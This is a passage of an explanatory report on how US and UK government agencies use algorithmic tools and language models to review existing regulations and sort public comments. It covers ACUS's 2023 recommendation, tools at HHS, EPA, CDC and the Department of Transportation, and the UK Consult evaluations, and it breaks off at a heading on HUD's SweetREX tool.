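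Agencies cut 12 million words from their guidance documents, nearly half the total, almost entirely by deleting whole documents. The human resources department went from 1.5 million words of guidance to none. The tool's main suggestion was instead to shorten documents by 10% to 50%, but many agencies said they had run out of time to do so.

Virginia's regulations often cite only some of the statutes that authorise them, and almost never cite federal law. To compare such a rule with its legal basis, the tool has to search all of Virginia and federal law. The office warned that this search tends to produce false positives. An agency that trusts the result might repeal a rule that a statute requires.

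### Checking a citation and judging a rule

An official can check a broken citation without relying on the tool. For example, she can open the code, see that the standard for lowfat cottage cheese is gone, and find the 1996 notice that revoked it. If the tool is wrong, she will usually find out this way. At ten minutes each, one person could check HHS's 300 broken citations in little more than a week. She also has to read the sentence around the error, as the ombudsman rule shows, but that takes only a few minutes.

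A claim that a rule is unnecessary is much harder to check. Virginia's housing officials concluded that some insulation standards and some limits on the height of stair steps made houses more expensive without making them meaningfully safer. The revision of the state's building and fire codes had taken about two years and more than 40 public meetings with builders, fire officials and others. An LLM could recommend the same changes in seconds, and might be right. But nobody could confirm that by rereading the code, because the answer depends on how often people fall on steep stairs and how much the state is willing to make buyers pay to prevent it. How much to make buyers pay is a political choice, so an official who accepts the recommendation is adopting a policy view as well as a finding.

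Many outputs of these projects fall in between. A text search can prove that a rule requires three paper copies, but someone has to ask whether three offices still use them. A lawyer has to judge whether a rule conflicts with a statute, and may have to look for authority that the rule doesn't cite. The Virginia Office of Regulatory Management also wants agencies to use AI to compare their rules with those of other states. If no neighbouring state requires October boiler tests, the boiler rule is unusual, but the states without it may have more carbon monoxide leaks.

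Officials working without a tool did not necessarily do better. The Virginia office complained that agencies used to declare their old regulations necessary every four years without any real analysis. Officials can evidently approve existing rules as thoughtlessly as they might approve a machine's list of repeals. A tool that gives them specific reasons to doubt a rule could lead them to review it properly, provided that they have time to look into those reasons and can reject the suggestion.

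The targets in Ohio and Virginia made it harder for agencies to refuse recommended cuts, but apparently not impossible. Twenty of Virginia's 66 agencies finished with reductions below 25%, and the state health department removed less than 1% of its 14,475 requirements. The regulatory office did not report what the tool had recommended to these agencies, so their low figures may reflect careful refusals, a shortage of time or a lack of interest.

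HHS intended to move from correcting clerical errors to reviewing policy. It wrote in the Clean-Up rule that future tools would also look for regulations that were "ineffective, insufficient, or excessively burdensome", and that its specialists would again review what the tools flagged. A specialist can validate a citation by looking up a section number, but to validate the claim that a rule is too burdensome, she would have to estimate its costs and benefits and decide how much cost is acceptable. That is much of the work of making a rule.

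## The 2023 federal recommendation on tools for reviewing existing rules

On 15 June 2023 the members of the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) adopted Recommendation 2023-3, advising agencies to assess whether algorithmic tools could help them find rules that are outmoded or redundant, contain typographic errors or wrong cross-references, or overlap with other rules or standards. ACUS did not go as far as endorsing HHS's plan to move from clerical errors to policy.

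ACUS gave no advice for or against using the tools for harder tasks, such as identifying rules that agencies may need to modify, strengthen or eliminate to serve a statute's goals better or reduce burdens. It explained that agencies had only recently begun to use the tools and that the risks and benefits of these tasks were "still unclear".

ACUS's *Artificial Intelligence in Retrospective Review of Agency Rules* (2023), a draft of 7 April, contains the same exclusion. ACUS's revised draft of 28 April, *Algorithmic Tools in Retrospective Review of Agency Rules* (2023), adds as a further reason that the harder tasks might raise more issues about how agencies make decisions, including the concerns listed earlier in the text. One of those concerns was the "full or partial displacement of human decision making and discretion". The adopted text keeps this reason.

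ACUS also changed the list of tasks it did endorse. On 7 April the list included finding rules that "might benefit from elaboration or clarification". By 28 April ACUS had replaced this with finding rules that overlap. The change fits a distinction in the study ACUS had commissioned, *Algorithmic Tools in Retrospective Review of Agency Rules*. Sharkey (2023) wrote there that a typographic error or a wrong cross-reference has an objectively correct answer, whereas whether a rule needs clarifying or is too burdensome is "arguably completely subjective".

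She put outdated and redundant rules in between, because an old rule may not be obsolete and two overlapping rules may both be needed. ACUS also endorsed using tools to find these rules, which makes its boundary hard to apply. For example, the boiler rule names a paper form that no longer exists, and ACUS endorsed using a tool to flag such a rule as outmoded. But if the deputy secretary repeals the October test instead of updating the form, she has decided that the test isn't worth its cost. The flag gives her no information about whether it is, although the word "outmoded" beside the rule might suggest otherwise.

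### Sharkey's interviews

Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, based her study on 48 interviews, nearly all conducted between January and May 2022. She spoke to people who worked on four agency projects, officials at eight other agencies, and representatives of seven outside groups. She had approached 16 agencies and 11 groups, and those with an interest in the subject may have been more likely to agree. Only one of the seven groups, the National Federation of Independent Business, represented businesses that have to obey the rules.

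Of the four projects, only the one at HHS had led to changes in regulations. HHS called it "AI for Deregulation" and ran it with RegExplorer, the Deloitte tool that Ohio also used. The department sent the flagged rules to its component agencies, whose staff gave Sharkey their views on the results. Staff at the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) found a "not insignificant" number of false positives, such as citations flagged as broken that CMS had already replaced elsewhere. The list was also "really long", and tracing each item back to its context took a lot of time. Specialists at the Food and Drug Administration thought the tool had done a "pretty good job", but they also found errors.

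Specialists at both agencies checked the output and rejected some of it. This is the study's most direct evidence on over-reliance, and it is fairly encouraging. But the specialists were mostly checking citations, so the study offers little evidence on whether they would examine a recommended repeal as closely.

The Department of Transportation had a dashboard that covered its 10,740 pages of regulations. It counted words such as "shall" and "must", measured sentence length and complexity, and showed when each rule last changed. Scholars had criticised the underlying software because it counts words that impose obligations but ignores exceptions to those obligations. Virginia's requirement count has much the same weakness. The department's staff had not used the dashboard to review rules, although some wanted a tool that would help an analyst "know where to start".

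The Defense Department's GAMECHANGER was much more widely used. Staff could search the department's policies, see which ones referred to each other, and compare a draft paragraph with existing paragraphs of similar meaning. The tool made this comparison with a transformer, the type of neural network that underlies LLMs. One former official said that questions from Congress that had taken staff four months to answer took four seconds with the tool. Former officials estimated that it saved almost $11 million a year, but the department had never calculated the total. GAMECHANGER contained policy and guidance documents rather than regulations, and nobody had yet used it for retrospective review.

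CMS and the General Services Administration (GSA), which supplies shared services to other agencies, tried a different approach with two Dutch organisations. People translated rules into a formal model of who must do what and under which conditions. Software could then compare two rules even if they used different words for the same thing. In a three-month pilot, the software found contradictions in the rules on subsidies for portable oxygen systems.

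CMS considered the pilot a success. But it had chosen these rules because it already knew about the contradictions, so the pilot tested whether the software could find a known problem. To learn how often the software missed problems or reported false ones, CMS would have had to try it on rules that nobody had searched for contradictions.

Officials at seven of the eight other agencies were open to using AI in retrospective review. One wanted a tool that would flag her agency's cross-references whenever another rule changed. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, which regulates offshore drilling, had an especially good reason to want help because its rules incorporate about 125 industry standards. Each year it must review revised standards that total about 25 times the length of its own regulations. ACUS's recommendation later mentioned rules that incorporate such standards.

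The officials worried mainly about priorities, money and staff. None of the eight agencies thought it could realistically build its own tool. In response, ACUS advised agencies to compare the merits of building a tool, borrowing one from another agency and buying one, and it encouraged GSA to keep developing tools and to share them.

The outside groups talked more about human judgment. Five of the seven representatives would accept a tool that flagged rules for review, as long as it assisted experts and did not make the decisions. The other two, who called themselves sceptics, argued that regulations depend too heavily on context, and one warned that a tool might flag too many rules or too few.

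Several representatives also wanted public involvement, but they disagreed about when it was necessary. One thought an agency should publish the list of flagged rules for comment. Another thought comment on the use of AI mattered if an agency was imposing a new obligation, but less so if it was "removing regulations and cleaning up the book", unless somebody wanted the area regulated. That exception would probably cover many repeals, including the one in the boiler example, where both the tenants and the heating engineer want the rule.

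Two representatives said that HHS's SUNSET rule had "poisoned the well" for retrospective review. One suspected officials of "hiding the true reasons of the decisions behind the AI".

Some agencies already ask the public for help at this stage. The Federal Trade Commission publishes a ten-year schedule of reviews, often invites comments before it proposes any change, and sometimes relies on readers to point out technical errors. A CMS official said that her office relies heavily on public comments because retrospective review is difficult even for experts. By contrast, the Department of Education rescinded outdated guidance documents in 2020 after an eight-month review by hand, without asking for comments, and then had to publish corrections to its list. Early comment may therefore be useful whether or not an agency uses a tool. It can also help an agency find outdated rules that a tool has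 missed, if the agency asks about all its rules and not only the flagged ones.

### What ACUS asks of officials

The adopted recommendation has nine paragraphs. Several of them changed between April and June:

| Subject | 7 April draft | 28 April draft | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and assessment | Decision makers who use a tool should have training and assess its output "for further consideration" | No change | Staff who use a tool should have training, and decision makers should assess its output "before relying on it" |
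| Source code | Agencies should make sure it is public, or else publish key information about the tool | No change | Agencies should consider open-source tools, and should publish key information in every case |
| Explaining a tool's role in a new rulemaking | Necessary if the review "serves as a basis" for the rulemaking | Necessary if the analysis "will influence" the rulemaking | Same as 28 April |
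| Internal oversight | Agencies should develop it | Agencies should consider developing it | Same as 28 April |
| Pilot projects | Agencies should consider them, to measure how well tools work | No provision | No provision |

Only the paragraph on training and assessment covers what a deciding official should do with a tool's output. The new wording is more realistic, because the person who runs a tool is often not the person who decides. It is also stricter about timing, since it calls for the official to assess the output before relying on it. But ACUS no longer asks that the official be trained unless she also uses the tool.

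ACUS didn't define a careful assessment either. If the deputy secretary spent thirty seconds on each of the 140 flagged sections, her department could still claim to have followed the advice. ACUS might have suggested that she record why she agreed with a flag, or that her staff check a sample of the other 2,860 sections. Without a step like these, nobody can tell later whether she assessed the output or just approved it.

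The change on source code disappointed some people, presumably including Sharkey. In their essay *Artificial Intelligence for Retrospective Regulatory Review* (2023), Sharkey and Cade Mallett took the "uncompromising" view that these tools must be open source. They pointed to GAMECHANGER, whose code is nearly all public, so another agency could adopt it cheaply and without depending on a single supplier. Much of RegExplorer, by contrast, is proprietary.

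For an LLM, though, the other half of the change may be more valuable, because the source code would reveal less than the prompt and the scores. Under the April drafts, an agency with an open-source tool had to publish only the code. In the adopted text, ACUS asks every agency to publish "key information" about a tool's development, operation and use, but leaves agencies to decide what counts as key. Someone asked in the margin of the 7 April draft whether there were opportunities for "explainability/interpretability", but ACUS does not advise agencies in the final text to choose tools whose results they can explain.

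ACUS's general statement of January 2021, *Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, was more tentative about disclosure than the 2023 recommendation. In it, ACUS suggested that agencies consider telling the public the purpose of their transparency measures, such as making an AI system more legitimate or its decisions easier to review. In 2023, ACUS recommended that agencies disclose whether and how they use a tool when they publish a plan for reviewing their rules or a description of a review. Sharkey and Mallett noted that the public learned of the tool used in the HHS project only when the final rule came out.

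The change from "serves as a basis" to "will influence" matters because Judge Tatel's opinion leaves a gap for studies an agency doesn't rely on. ACUS's advice would still apply to the boiler rule, since the housing department's scores influenced the choice of rule even if the department never cited them. Rulemaking includes repeal, so the department should explain how the tool contributed, but ACUS did not say when. FMCSA explained its crash model only after it was too late for anyone to comment on it.

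The Administrative Conference of the United States wrote in its Federal Register summary that the recommendation also discusses how to design tools in a way that promotes "public participation". The Conference did not recommend, in any of the nine paragraphs, that an agency take comments on a tool or on the rules it has flagged. People can comment in the ordinary way if the agency later proposes a repeal, but not if it uses the good-cause exception, as HHS did for its Clean-Up rule.

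The dropped paragraph on pilot projects was the only one in which ACUS expressly called for measuring how well a tool works. Agencies can still run such tests as part of internal oversight, though ACUS did not ask them to publish an error rate. They can hardly judge whether a tool is accurate, as ACUS recommends in the first paragraph, without some kind of test.

In a smaller change, the committee that drafted the text replaced "Artificial Intelligence" in the title with "Algorithmic Tools". Morrison (2023), in *Comment from Senior Fellow Alan Morrison on Artificial Intelligence in Retrospective Review*, suggested putting "Using" in front. The last marked-up version, ACUS's *Artificial Intelligence in Retrospective Review* (2023), is dated 12 June, three days before the vote.

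### How far the advice reaches

ACUS can study agencies' procedures and recommend improvements, but it cannot order anyone to adopt them. NYU Law (2023) describes ACUS's recommendations as nonbinding, and in the nine paragraphs ACUS says only what agencies "should" do. An agency that hides its use of a tool does not break the law just by ignoring ACUS, so a challenger would have to show that the agency had violated the APA or another statute.

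Agencies sometimes follow instructions that don't bind them. Sharkey found that three independent agencies, the Federal Trade Commission, the Surface Transportation Board and the National Credit Union Administration, had voluntarily followed presidential orders on retrospective review. ACUS, as an advisory body, has less influence than a president, but outsiders can use its advice as a standard of good practice. Public Citizen, the group that challenged the rule on truck drivers' hours, has cited that advice in arguing that agencies should disclose their use of AI in rulemaking.

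The recommendation covers LLMs, at least in principle. On 7 April ACUS defined an algorithmic tool as a process that uses "a series of rules", and by 28 April it had added "or inferences drawn from data". A department that asks an LLM to find duplicate rules is therefore using the kind of tool ACUS had in mind, for a task ACUS endorsed.

The advice fits less well if the LLM also recommends repeal and drafts the documents. ACUS was writing about a tool that finds existing rules that may need changes, which officials then look into before they develop a new rule. It asked agencies to explain how a tool contributed to "the decision to develop the new rule". An agency could explain this fully without mentioning that an LLM wrote the preamble. Recommending repeal may also be one of the harder tasks that ACUS left aside, if the LLM's reason is that the rule is too burdensome or no longer serves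 its statute.

In 2022, when Sharkey did most of her interviews, agencies had a practical reason not to hand those tasks to a tool. HHS had promised not to use AI for the assessments under the SUNSET rule because, as Sharkey reports, the technology could detect whether a regulation had been amended but could not "easily determine" whether it met the statutory criteria for review. These criteria include whether the regulation is still needed. An LLM will readily produce an answer to that question for every HHS regulation, which removes the practical obstacle but doesn't make the answers any easier to check.

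In 2024, ACUS adopted further advice on algorithmic tools, this time on their use in enforcement rather than in reviewing rules. Its chair, Andy Fois, also co-led a workshop session on generative AI in developing and evaluating rules, according to the IBM Center for The Business of Government. Participants discussed what agencies were already doing, the benefits and risks, and how President Biden's October 2023 order on AI would affect the next steps. The discussion was not an ACUS recommendation, and neither it nor the enforcement advice covers how an official should assess an LLM's recommendation to repeal a rule.

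## Sorting public comments by machine

Public comment can catch mistakes that an agency's staff or software missed, because many of the people who know how a rule would work in practice are outside the agency. They include power plant operators, lift mechanics and residents of flats.

An agency can't ignore public comments, because it must answer the significant ones. Courts generally treat a comment as significant if it raises a relevant point that, if true, would undermine the agency's reasoning or require a change to the rule. It doesn't matter how many people make the point. EPA tells commenters that the process "is not a vote" and that one comment with good evidence often helps the agency more than a thousand form letters.

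A 2024 Supreme Court case shows how much can depend on a short passage in a comment. EPA had issued a plan for 23 states to reduce ozone pollution that drifts across state borders. Some commenters had warned that its cost calculations might not hold if some of the states dropped out. By five votes to four, the Court put the plan on hold because EPA had probably not given a reasoned answer. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented, doubted that anyone had raised the point clearly enough to require one. A sorting tool may well miss an objection like this, since even the justices disagreed about whether the comments contained it.

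### How 100,000 comments become forty paragraphs

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, recalled at a panel in July 2026 that before agencies had software to sort comments, contractors photocopied them, cut them up and put the pieces into categories. He thought language software now did this quickly and rather effectively, according to Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*.

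Suppose the housing department from the boiler example proposes to require owners of subsidised blocks with flat roofs to add thick insulation, and it receives 100,000 comments. One is from a structural engineer who supports insulation but is worried about snow. Heat escaping through a badly insulated roof melts some of the snow on it. After the work, more snow would stay there, and some older roofs may be too weak to carry it. She asks the department to require a structural check first. Her comment is clearly significant because, if she is right, the rule could cause roofs to collapse.

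EPA staff begin by downloading the comments, converting them to a standard format and giving them topic codes, according to Cadmus, a consulting firm that wants to automate parts of this work. The conversion can lose information. The engineer attached her load calculation as a scanned drawing, so the tool receives only the text of her letter.

Software then removes duplicates. Of the 100,000 comments, 82,000 are copies of four campaign letters, with or without small changes. Merging identical copies is harmless, but people often add a few lines of their own. If the software treats letters that are 90% the same as copies, it will discard 50 original words someone added at the end of a 600-word campaign letter. The engineer wrote her own letter, so it survives this step. If she had added her warning to a campaign letter, the software might have discarded it. The public might not have seen it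 either, because EPA usually posts one representative sample of the duplicates and near duplicates from a mass campaign, along with the total count.

The tool sorts the remaining 18,000 comments into forty topics. The engineer's letter mentions roofs, insulation, heat and winter, so the tool puts it in a group of 6,200 comments, most of them from tenants with cold top-floor flats. Grouping by argument would be safer, but the tool would have to identify snow load as a separate argument and keep it separate when it shortens the list to forty.

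Next, the tool labels each commenter's position. It correctly labels the engineer a supporter, because she supports the rule's aim, but the label omits that she wants to change the text. Officials who look for problems mainly in opposing comments are then less likely to read hers.

Some tools also pick out "substantive" comments, and the result depends on who writes the instructions. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights warned at the July panel that officials could just as easily have a tool ignore every comment that mentions race or gender. An instruction to look for data and legal citations is less hostile, but it can also do damage. The tool may not count a tenant's description of ice falling from her roof as substantive, even though she has seen something that the department hasn't.

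An LLM then summarises each group. For the engineer's group, it writes that commenters describe cold flats and high heating bills and strongly support insulation. The summary is accurate for nearly all of them. Given another prompt, the LLM drafts a reply in which the department thanks the commenters and agrees that insulation will make homes warmer. The deputy secretary reads all forty summaries and forty replies and finds nothing wrong.

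She might still find the letter by chance. If she reads ten random letters from each group, her chance of seeing the engineer's is 1 in 620. If her staff check a random 500 of the 18,000 comments, their chance is under 3%. Even if ten engineers had raised the same objection, the chance that the sample included any of their letters would be only about one in four. Sampling is good for finding a tool's frequent mistakes, but it rarely turns up a single unusual letter. If the tool sorted every other comment correctly, the department could truthfully report an accuracy above 99.99%.

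A contractor sorting comments with scissors might also have lost the engineer's letter, especially when tired. An LLM at least processes every comment, and the department could instead ask it whether each letter describes a danger that the proposal doesn't mention. That would probably have found the engineer's letter, but it might also flag 900 others that somebody would have to read.

PNNL, a US government laboratory, described early tests from April 2024 in which an LLM had to mark the separate comments within letters about environmental reviews and sort them into categories. The LLM marked comments inconsistently, and the categories were not reliably useful. The laboratory warned that simple chat-style use could create more work for experts. Its later system splits the work into small tasks, such as summarising each letter and then extracting each concern with a quotation. Officials can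 quickly check a quotation against the letter, but this check won't reveal concerns the system failed to extract.

*Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), an essay on the website of a Harvard law journal, argues that agencies should not use an LLM if checking its output takes as much effort as doing the work themselves. That may be the case for comments, because staff may have to read them anyway to find out whether a summary is complete. The essay also suggests two tests that take less effort. An agency could run the tool on the comments from an old rulemaking and compare the result with its own earlier analysis, or it could check whether the tool's summaries of new comments cover a sample that staff independently consider significant.

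Both tests seem worthwhile, although staff would probably choose letters from well-known companies and campaign groups for the second. The department could test whether an unknown engineer's objection would reach the summaries by adding twenty invented objections to a copy of the comment file and counting how many appear.

### The tools at three US agencies

In July 2023 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, proposed to amend its foreign quarantine regulation. Its staff had been reviewing comments by hand, so they tried topic modelling, which groups texts by the words they share, and sentiment analysis, which measures their tone. Neither method shows what a commenter wants. For example, a furious letter may support a rule because the writer is angry about what happens without it.

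CDC used generative AI to label each commenter's position, according to HHS's *Using Generative AI for Stance Analysis of Public Comments*. It preferred this to training a classifier by hand because a classifier trained on the arguments about one rule may not work for the next. The HHS entry lists the documentation on training and evaluation data as missing or unavailable, and it doesn't specify a human check, although the tool is meant to help regulatory analysts. HHS (2024) listed the project's stage as "Implementation and Assessment". Two years later, *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026) reported that CDC was using generative AI to judge whether commenters supported, opposed or were neutral about a proposed rule.

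The Department of Transportation has an "Enterprise AI Public Comment Processing Analyzer". According to the department's *Part I-AI Use Case Strategic Alignment*, AI can quickly categorise and synthesise large volumes of comments "for agency review", which would take fuller account of every stakeholder's input and reduce delays. Lee adds that the department uses agentic AI to categorise comments and detect their sentiment. The only human role mentioned in the department's description of the analyser is "agency review", which could mean reading the comments in each category or reading the synthesis. In the roof example, only a person who read the comments would have learned about the snow.

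EPA is much more specific on its docket page. For some rules, it may use AI to identify substantive comments, separate the arguments within them, and sort the arguments by theme for staff to consider. It may also use AI to summarize individual comments. EPA promises human supervision throughout. It states that it still bases its response on the comments themselves and that "responses to comments are drafted by humans."

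This is a better design than the one in the roof example. If EPA summarises each comment separately, the engineer's letter gets its own summary, which may well mention the snow. But the tool would still have to classify the letter as substantive, and staff would have to read thousands of summaries instead of forty.

The promise about drafting is also hard to reconcile with EPA's own AI inventory, the list of AI uses that each agency publishes every year. One entry, cited in the National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA’s Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026), describes a pilot in EPA's Region 8 that uses generative AI to summarise public comments and to draft responses. EPA didn't classify this use as high-impact because the output isn't the "principal basis" for decisions. The docket page may predate the pilot, or the region may use the tool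 for something other than national rules. Another entry covers a tool, which EPA had not yet deployed, for finding "substantive material" in comments on proposed rules.

EPA's notice about AI attracted attention in October 2025 because the agency was trying to finish several large repeals, including the repeal of its finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, on which its climate rules depended. Chemnick (2025), in *How EPA could use AI in the endangerment repeal*, reported that AI could save EPA time but also make its actions legally vulnerable, depending on how EPA used it and what it disclosed. Coglianese told her that the need for transparency grows as AI gets closer to major policy decisions, even if it only informs them. EPA's chief information officer, Carter Farmer, has promised that AI won't make policy decisions and that a human must review everything the agency's new staff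 tool does (Bloomberg Tax, *Trump's EPA Develops New AI Tool to Aid Staff, Not Decide Policy*).

Former federal officials warned Lee that courts might overturn rules because an agency used AI. One difficulty is that such systems are opaque, though this may matter less for sorting comments. A judge can see that the department never answered the engineer's letter without knowing why a tool grouped it with comments about cold flats. Opponents can also use an LLM to search the public comments for unanswered objections, and they need only one good one. But this all happens after the agency has issued the rule.

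### When software writes the comments

In June 2021 ACUS adopted Recommendation 2021-1, on mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments. A month earlier, New York's attorney general had reported that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments on a 2017 plan to repeal internet regulations were fake. Many carried the names of real people who had never sent them.

For mass comments, ACUS recommended reliable software that removes duplicates and can search for the unique content in each comment. It suggested that agencies might display only one example of identical comments, or only the parts that differ. If an engineer added a paragraph to a campaign letter, the second option would keep that paragraph visible. ACUS also advised agencies to flag computer-generated comments where feasible, and to note in the final rule if they knowingly relied on any. It said that people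 whose names someone else had used should be able to have the comment removed from the online docket or made anonymous.

Most of this advice assumes that an agency can recognise a computer-generated comment, which was already doubtful in 2019. That year Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used a text generator far weaker than today's LLMs to write 1,001 comments on a Medicaid proposal from Idaho. He submitted them to the federal website, where they made up more than half of the total. People he asked to tell such comments from human ones did no better than chance.

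LLMs also let campaigns get around duplicate removal. A campaign that used to send 80,000 copies of one letter can now send 80,000 letters that make the same demand with different wording and personal stories. Software that compares wording won't merge them, so the agency needs a tool that compares meaning, which is more likely to merge the engineer's letter with the rest.

Invented evidence may be an even bigger problem. Suppose 300 letters each describe a different roof collapse and cite an engineering report, but only some of the collapses happened. An LLM can write such a letter in seconds, while a staff member may need an hour to find out whether the report exists. Checking all 300 would delay the rule, but without any checks the department may dismiss a real danger as spam.

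Discarding comments just because an LLM wrote them would be a mistake. A tenant who has never read a regulation can now ask an LLM to explain the roof proposal and help her write to the department about her leaking ceiling. Her comment is still evidence of what happened in her flat. An argument can also be correct regardless of who wrote it. If an LLM had spotted the snow problem before any engineer did, the department would be foolish to ignore the warning.

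Personal testimony is different, because a story about a collapsed roof has value only if somebody saw it happen. ACUS suggested that agencies consider checking that a human pressed "submit", but this doesn't establish that anyone saw the event. If LLMs write both the letters and the summaries, a letter may describe a problem that nobody outside the agency has noticed, and agency staff may never read about it.

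### Consult in Scotland

The most detailed public evidence on comment sorting comes from Britain. The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, a technical team inside the government, built a tool called Consult for public consultations run by the government. British ministers must conscientiously consider the responses but, unlike US agencies, have no general duty to answer every significant point in writing.

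The Scottish Government was the first to use Consult on a live consultation, which asked how to regulate cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. Between December 2024 and February 2025, 2,075 individuals and 132 organisations responded, according to the Scottish Government's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures*. Consult handled the open answers to six questions. Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), who belong to the team that built the tool, describe the process and results in *Consult Evaluation*.

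For each question, Consult processed all the answers and proposed a list of themes. Officials read a short list and a longer one, and asked for changes in several rounds. For instance, they split a theme about all legally protected characteristics into one for each characteristic. At first they saw three example answers per theme, which was too few to judge it by, so the team raised this to ten. Officials found the work tiring and slower than they had expected. They were also afraid of making mistakes, because nobody could edit the themes after sign-off.

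An LLM then assigned each answer to one or more themes. Six officials divided the answers among themselves and checked the assignments on a screen that showed each answer beside a list of tick boxes. Consult's choices were already ticked, and the officials could change them or save them as they were.

Makinson and colleagues measured agreement with an F1 score, which combines two proportions. Precision, P, is the share of Consult's themes that the official kept. Recall, R, is the share of the official's themes that Consult had found. The score for one answer is:

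F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If Consult assigns theme A to a response and the official would assign A and C, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and the F1 score is about 0.67. The average F1 score across all responses was 0.76, and officials left Consult's themes unchanged for 60% of responses. In an earlier evaluation, comparing two human reviewers with each other gave an F1 score of 0.81, and they chose exactly the same themes 62% of the time.

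The comparison suggests that Consult agreed with people nearly as much as people agree with each other. However, the Scottish officials started from Consult's ticks, so agreeing was the easiest option. They might have agreed less often if they had started with a blank form. The UK government's announcement, *Government-built "Humphrey" AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*, correctly states that experts "manually reviewed every response too", but readers could take this to mean that the experts did a separate analysis.

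The officials appear to have taken the check seriously. They added themes 1,671 times and removed them 763 times. The median check took 23 seconds, but many answers were very short. Those that officials checked in under five seconds averaged 12 words, while those that took more than a minute averaged 138 words and about one change.

The officials' changes made little difference to the order of the themes. On the second question, the top two themes swapped places, but no theme moved more than one place. Consult had counted 318 answers for one of the top two and 277 for the other. After the officials' changes, the counts were 250 and 329. On four of the six questions, a single theme moved four or five places. Makinson and colleagues consider the ranking more important than exact counts, because policymakers mostly want to know which themes are common.

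The results for uncommon points were worse. Consult could mark an answer as "Other" if the answer gave a reason that wasn't on the list. Consult used that label 47 times, while the officials used it 793 times. In about a third of the cases where officials added "Other", they also removed Consult's label "No Reason Given", so Consult had apparently found no clear reason where an official found one.

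Not all of these were failures by Consult. Officials also used "Other" for negative answers that had no obvious place, and sometimes they used it because they had overlooked an existing theme. When they reread the answers, they often felt that Consult's original long list had covered the point, and they regretted changing the themes so much. In those cases, the point was lost when a person or a program shortened the list. The same thing happens when the roof department reduces 18,000 comments to forty topics.

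This kind of loss barely changes the F1 score, because every answer has equal weight in the average. Missing the only engineer's answer lowers the score no more than missing the five-hundredth complaint about heating bills. The officials also had to judge Consult against themes that it had largely generated itself, so their coding could match Consult's perfectly even if both missed the same thing. Agreement between coders also does not show whether an objection is true, or whether anyone with authority read it.

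People discovered the problem with "Other" because they looked at every answer. The officials wanted to stop doing this, but they were uneasy about trusting Consult with no human checks. In May 2025, the British government announced that it would soon use Consult on major consultations without officials individually reviewing every response. Officials would still review the themes and the sorting through a dashboard with filters and a search function. An official could then find the engineer's response if she thought to search for "snow".

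### The evidence on water

Consult's next large task was for the Independent Water Commission, which was reviewing how the water industry in England and Wales is regulated. The British government said the tool sorted more than 50,000 responses into themes in about two hours for £240, and that experts needed 22 hours to check the results (UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*).

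The experts can't have read all 50,000 responses in 22 hours of checking, which would allow about 1.6 seconds per response. At the Scottish median of 23 seconds, a full check would have taken roughly 320 hours, even if every response had contained only one answer. The Commission said its evaluation compared Consult with human reviewers on a sample of responses.

| | Cosmetic procedures | Water |
|---|---|---|
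| Responses | 2,207 | 50,114 |
| F1 between Consult and people | 0.76 | 0.79 and 0.82, for two groups of reviewers |
| F1 between people | 0.81, from an earlier evaluation | 0.74 |
| Human checking | Every answer, with a median of 23 seconds | 22 hours in total |

These are good scores, and on water Consult agreed with each group of reviewers more than the two groups agreed with each other. The UK government also published a more flattering comparison, in which Consult agreed with at least one group almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. This comparison isn't fair, because whenever the groups disagreed, Consult could match either one and count as agreeing.

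The government expects Consult to save up to 75,000 days of analysis a year, which currently cost £20 million in staff time. The actual saving will depend on how much checking officials continue to do and how long they spend arguing about themes before the sorting starts.

The Commission's account of its method is more reassuring than the headline. Only 1,605 of the responses came through its online form, and more than 48,000 came from four campaigns. The Independent Water Commission (2025) says it used Consult for open answers that followed the format of its questionnaire. Two of the campaigns, with 4,146 responses, didn't follow that format, so it handled them separately. Policy experts individually analysed the long submissions from water companies, regulators and environmental groups, many of which also didn't follow the questionnaire.

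This division of work seems sensible because long submissions are more likely to contain detailed evidence, but it protects organisations better than individuals. An expert would have read an engineer's warning in a long report for a water company, but Consult would have sorted the same warning if she had typed it into a box on the online form.

For the questionnaire, the Commission mostly reported the three or five most common themes and the share of responses that mentioned each. The campaigns strongly influenced some of these figures. In its interim summary, Independent Water Commission (2025) counted 14,756 answers to a question about who should set priorities for the water system, and 13,268 of them came from a single joint campaign. The percentages for that question therefore mostly measure what the campaign's supporters think. Such figures are useful for understanding public opinion,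 but a warning from one person could never appear in a list of the most common themes, however accurately Consult had sorted it.

Outsiders could look for such a warning themselves if they had the responses. In *Independent Water Commission*, Hardy (2025), a junior environment minister, told Parliament that the decision whether to publish them was the Commission's, not the government's.

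## SweetREX at the housing department

The tools at HHS, EPA and in Scotland each did one or two jobs, such as finding broken citations or sorting letters. In 2025 a DOGE team at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) offered staff a tool called SweetREX for almost the whole process. It would pick the regulations to repeal, write the legal documents, group the public's comments and draft the final rule. The team called it an "AI solution for regulation extermination" on its title slide.

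Most of what the public knows about the tool comes from HUD's own papers. Democracy Forward, a legal group critical of the Trump administration, began requesting records on AI and deregulation in March 2025. It sued HUD and the State Department because neither had produced any. HUD later released a set of papers, including its *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool*, that contains slides, instructions for reviewers and a list of criteria. According to WIRED's *DOGE Used AI for Housing Policy. The Government Won't Say How*, HUD withheld other documents about DOGE's use of AI, partly by citing a privilege that doesn't exist.

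The tool is named after Christopher Sweet, who joined the DOGE team at HUD as a third-year university student. WIRED reported that he worked there alongside Scott Langmack, who came from a property technology start-up. According to his LinkedIn profile, Langmack now directs "deregulation AI" at the White House budget office. Democracy Forward's *Using AI for Governance and Personnel Decisions* recounts that Langmack forwarded the instructions in late May and early June 2025, in emails headed "HUD Dereg Spreadsheets". The instructions refer to the software only as "the system", but they describe the same columns as a shorter guide that names SweetREX.

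### From statute to final rule

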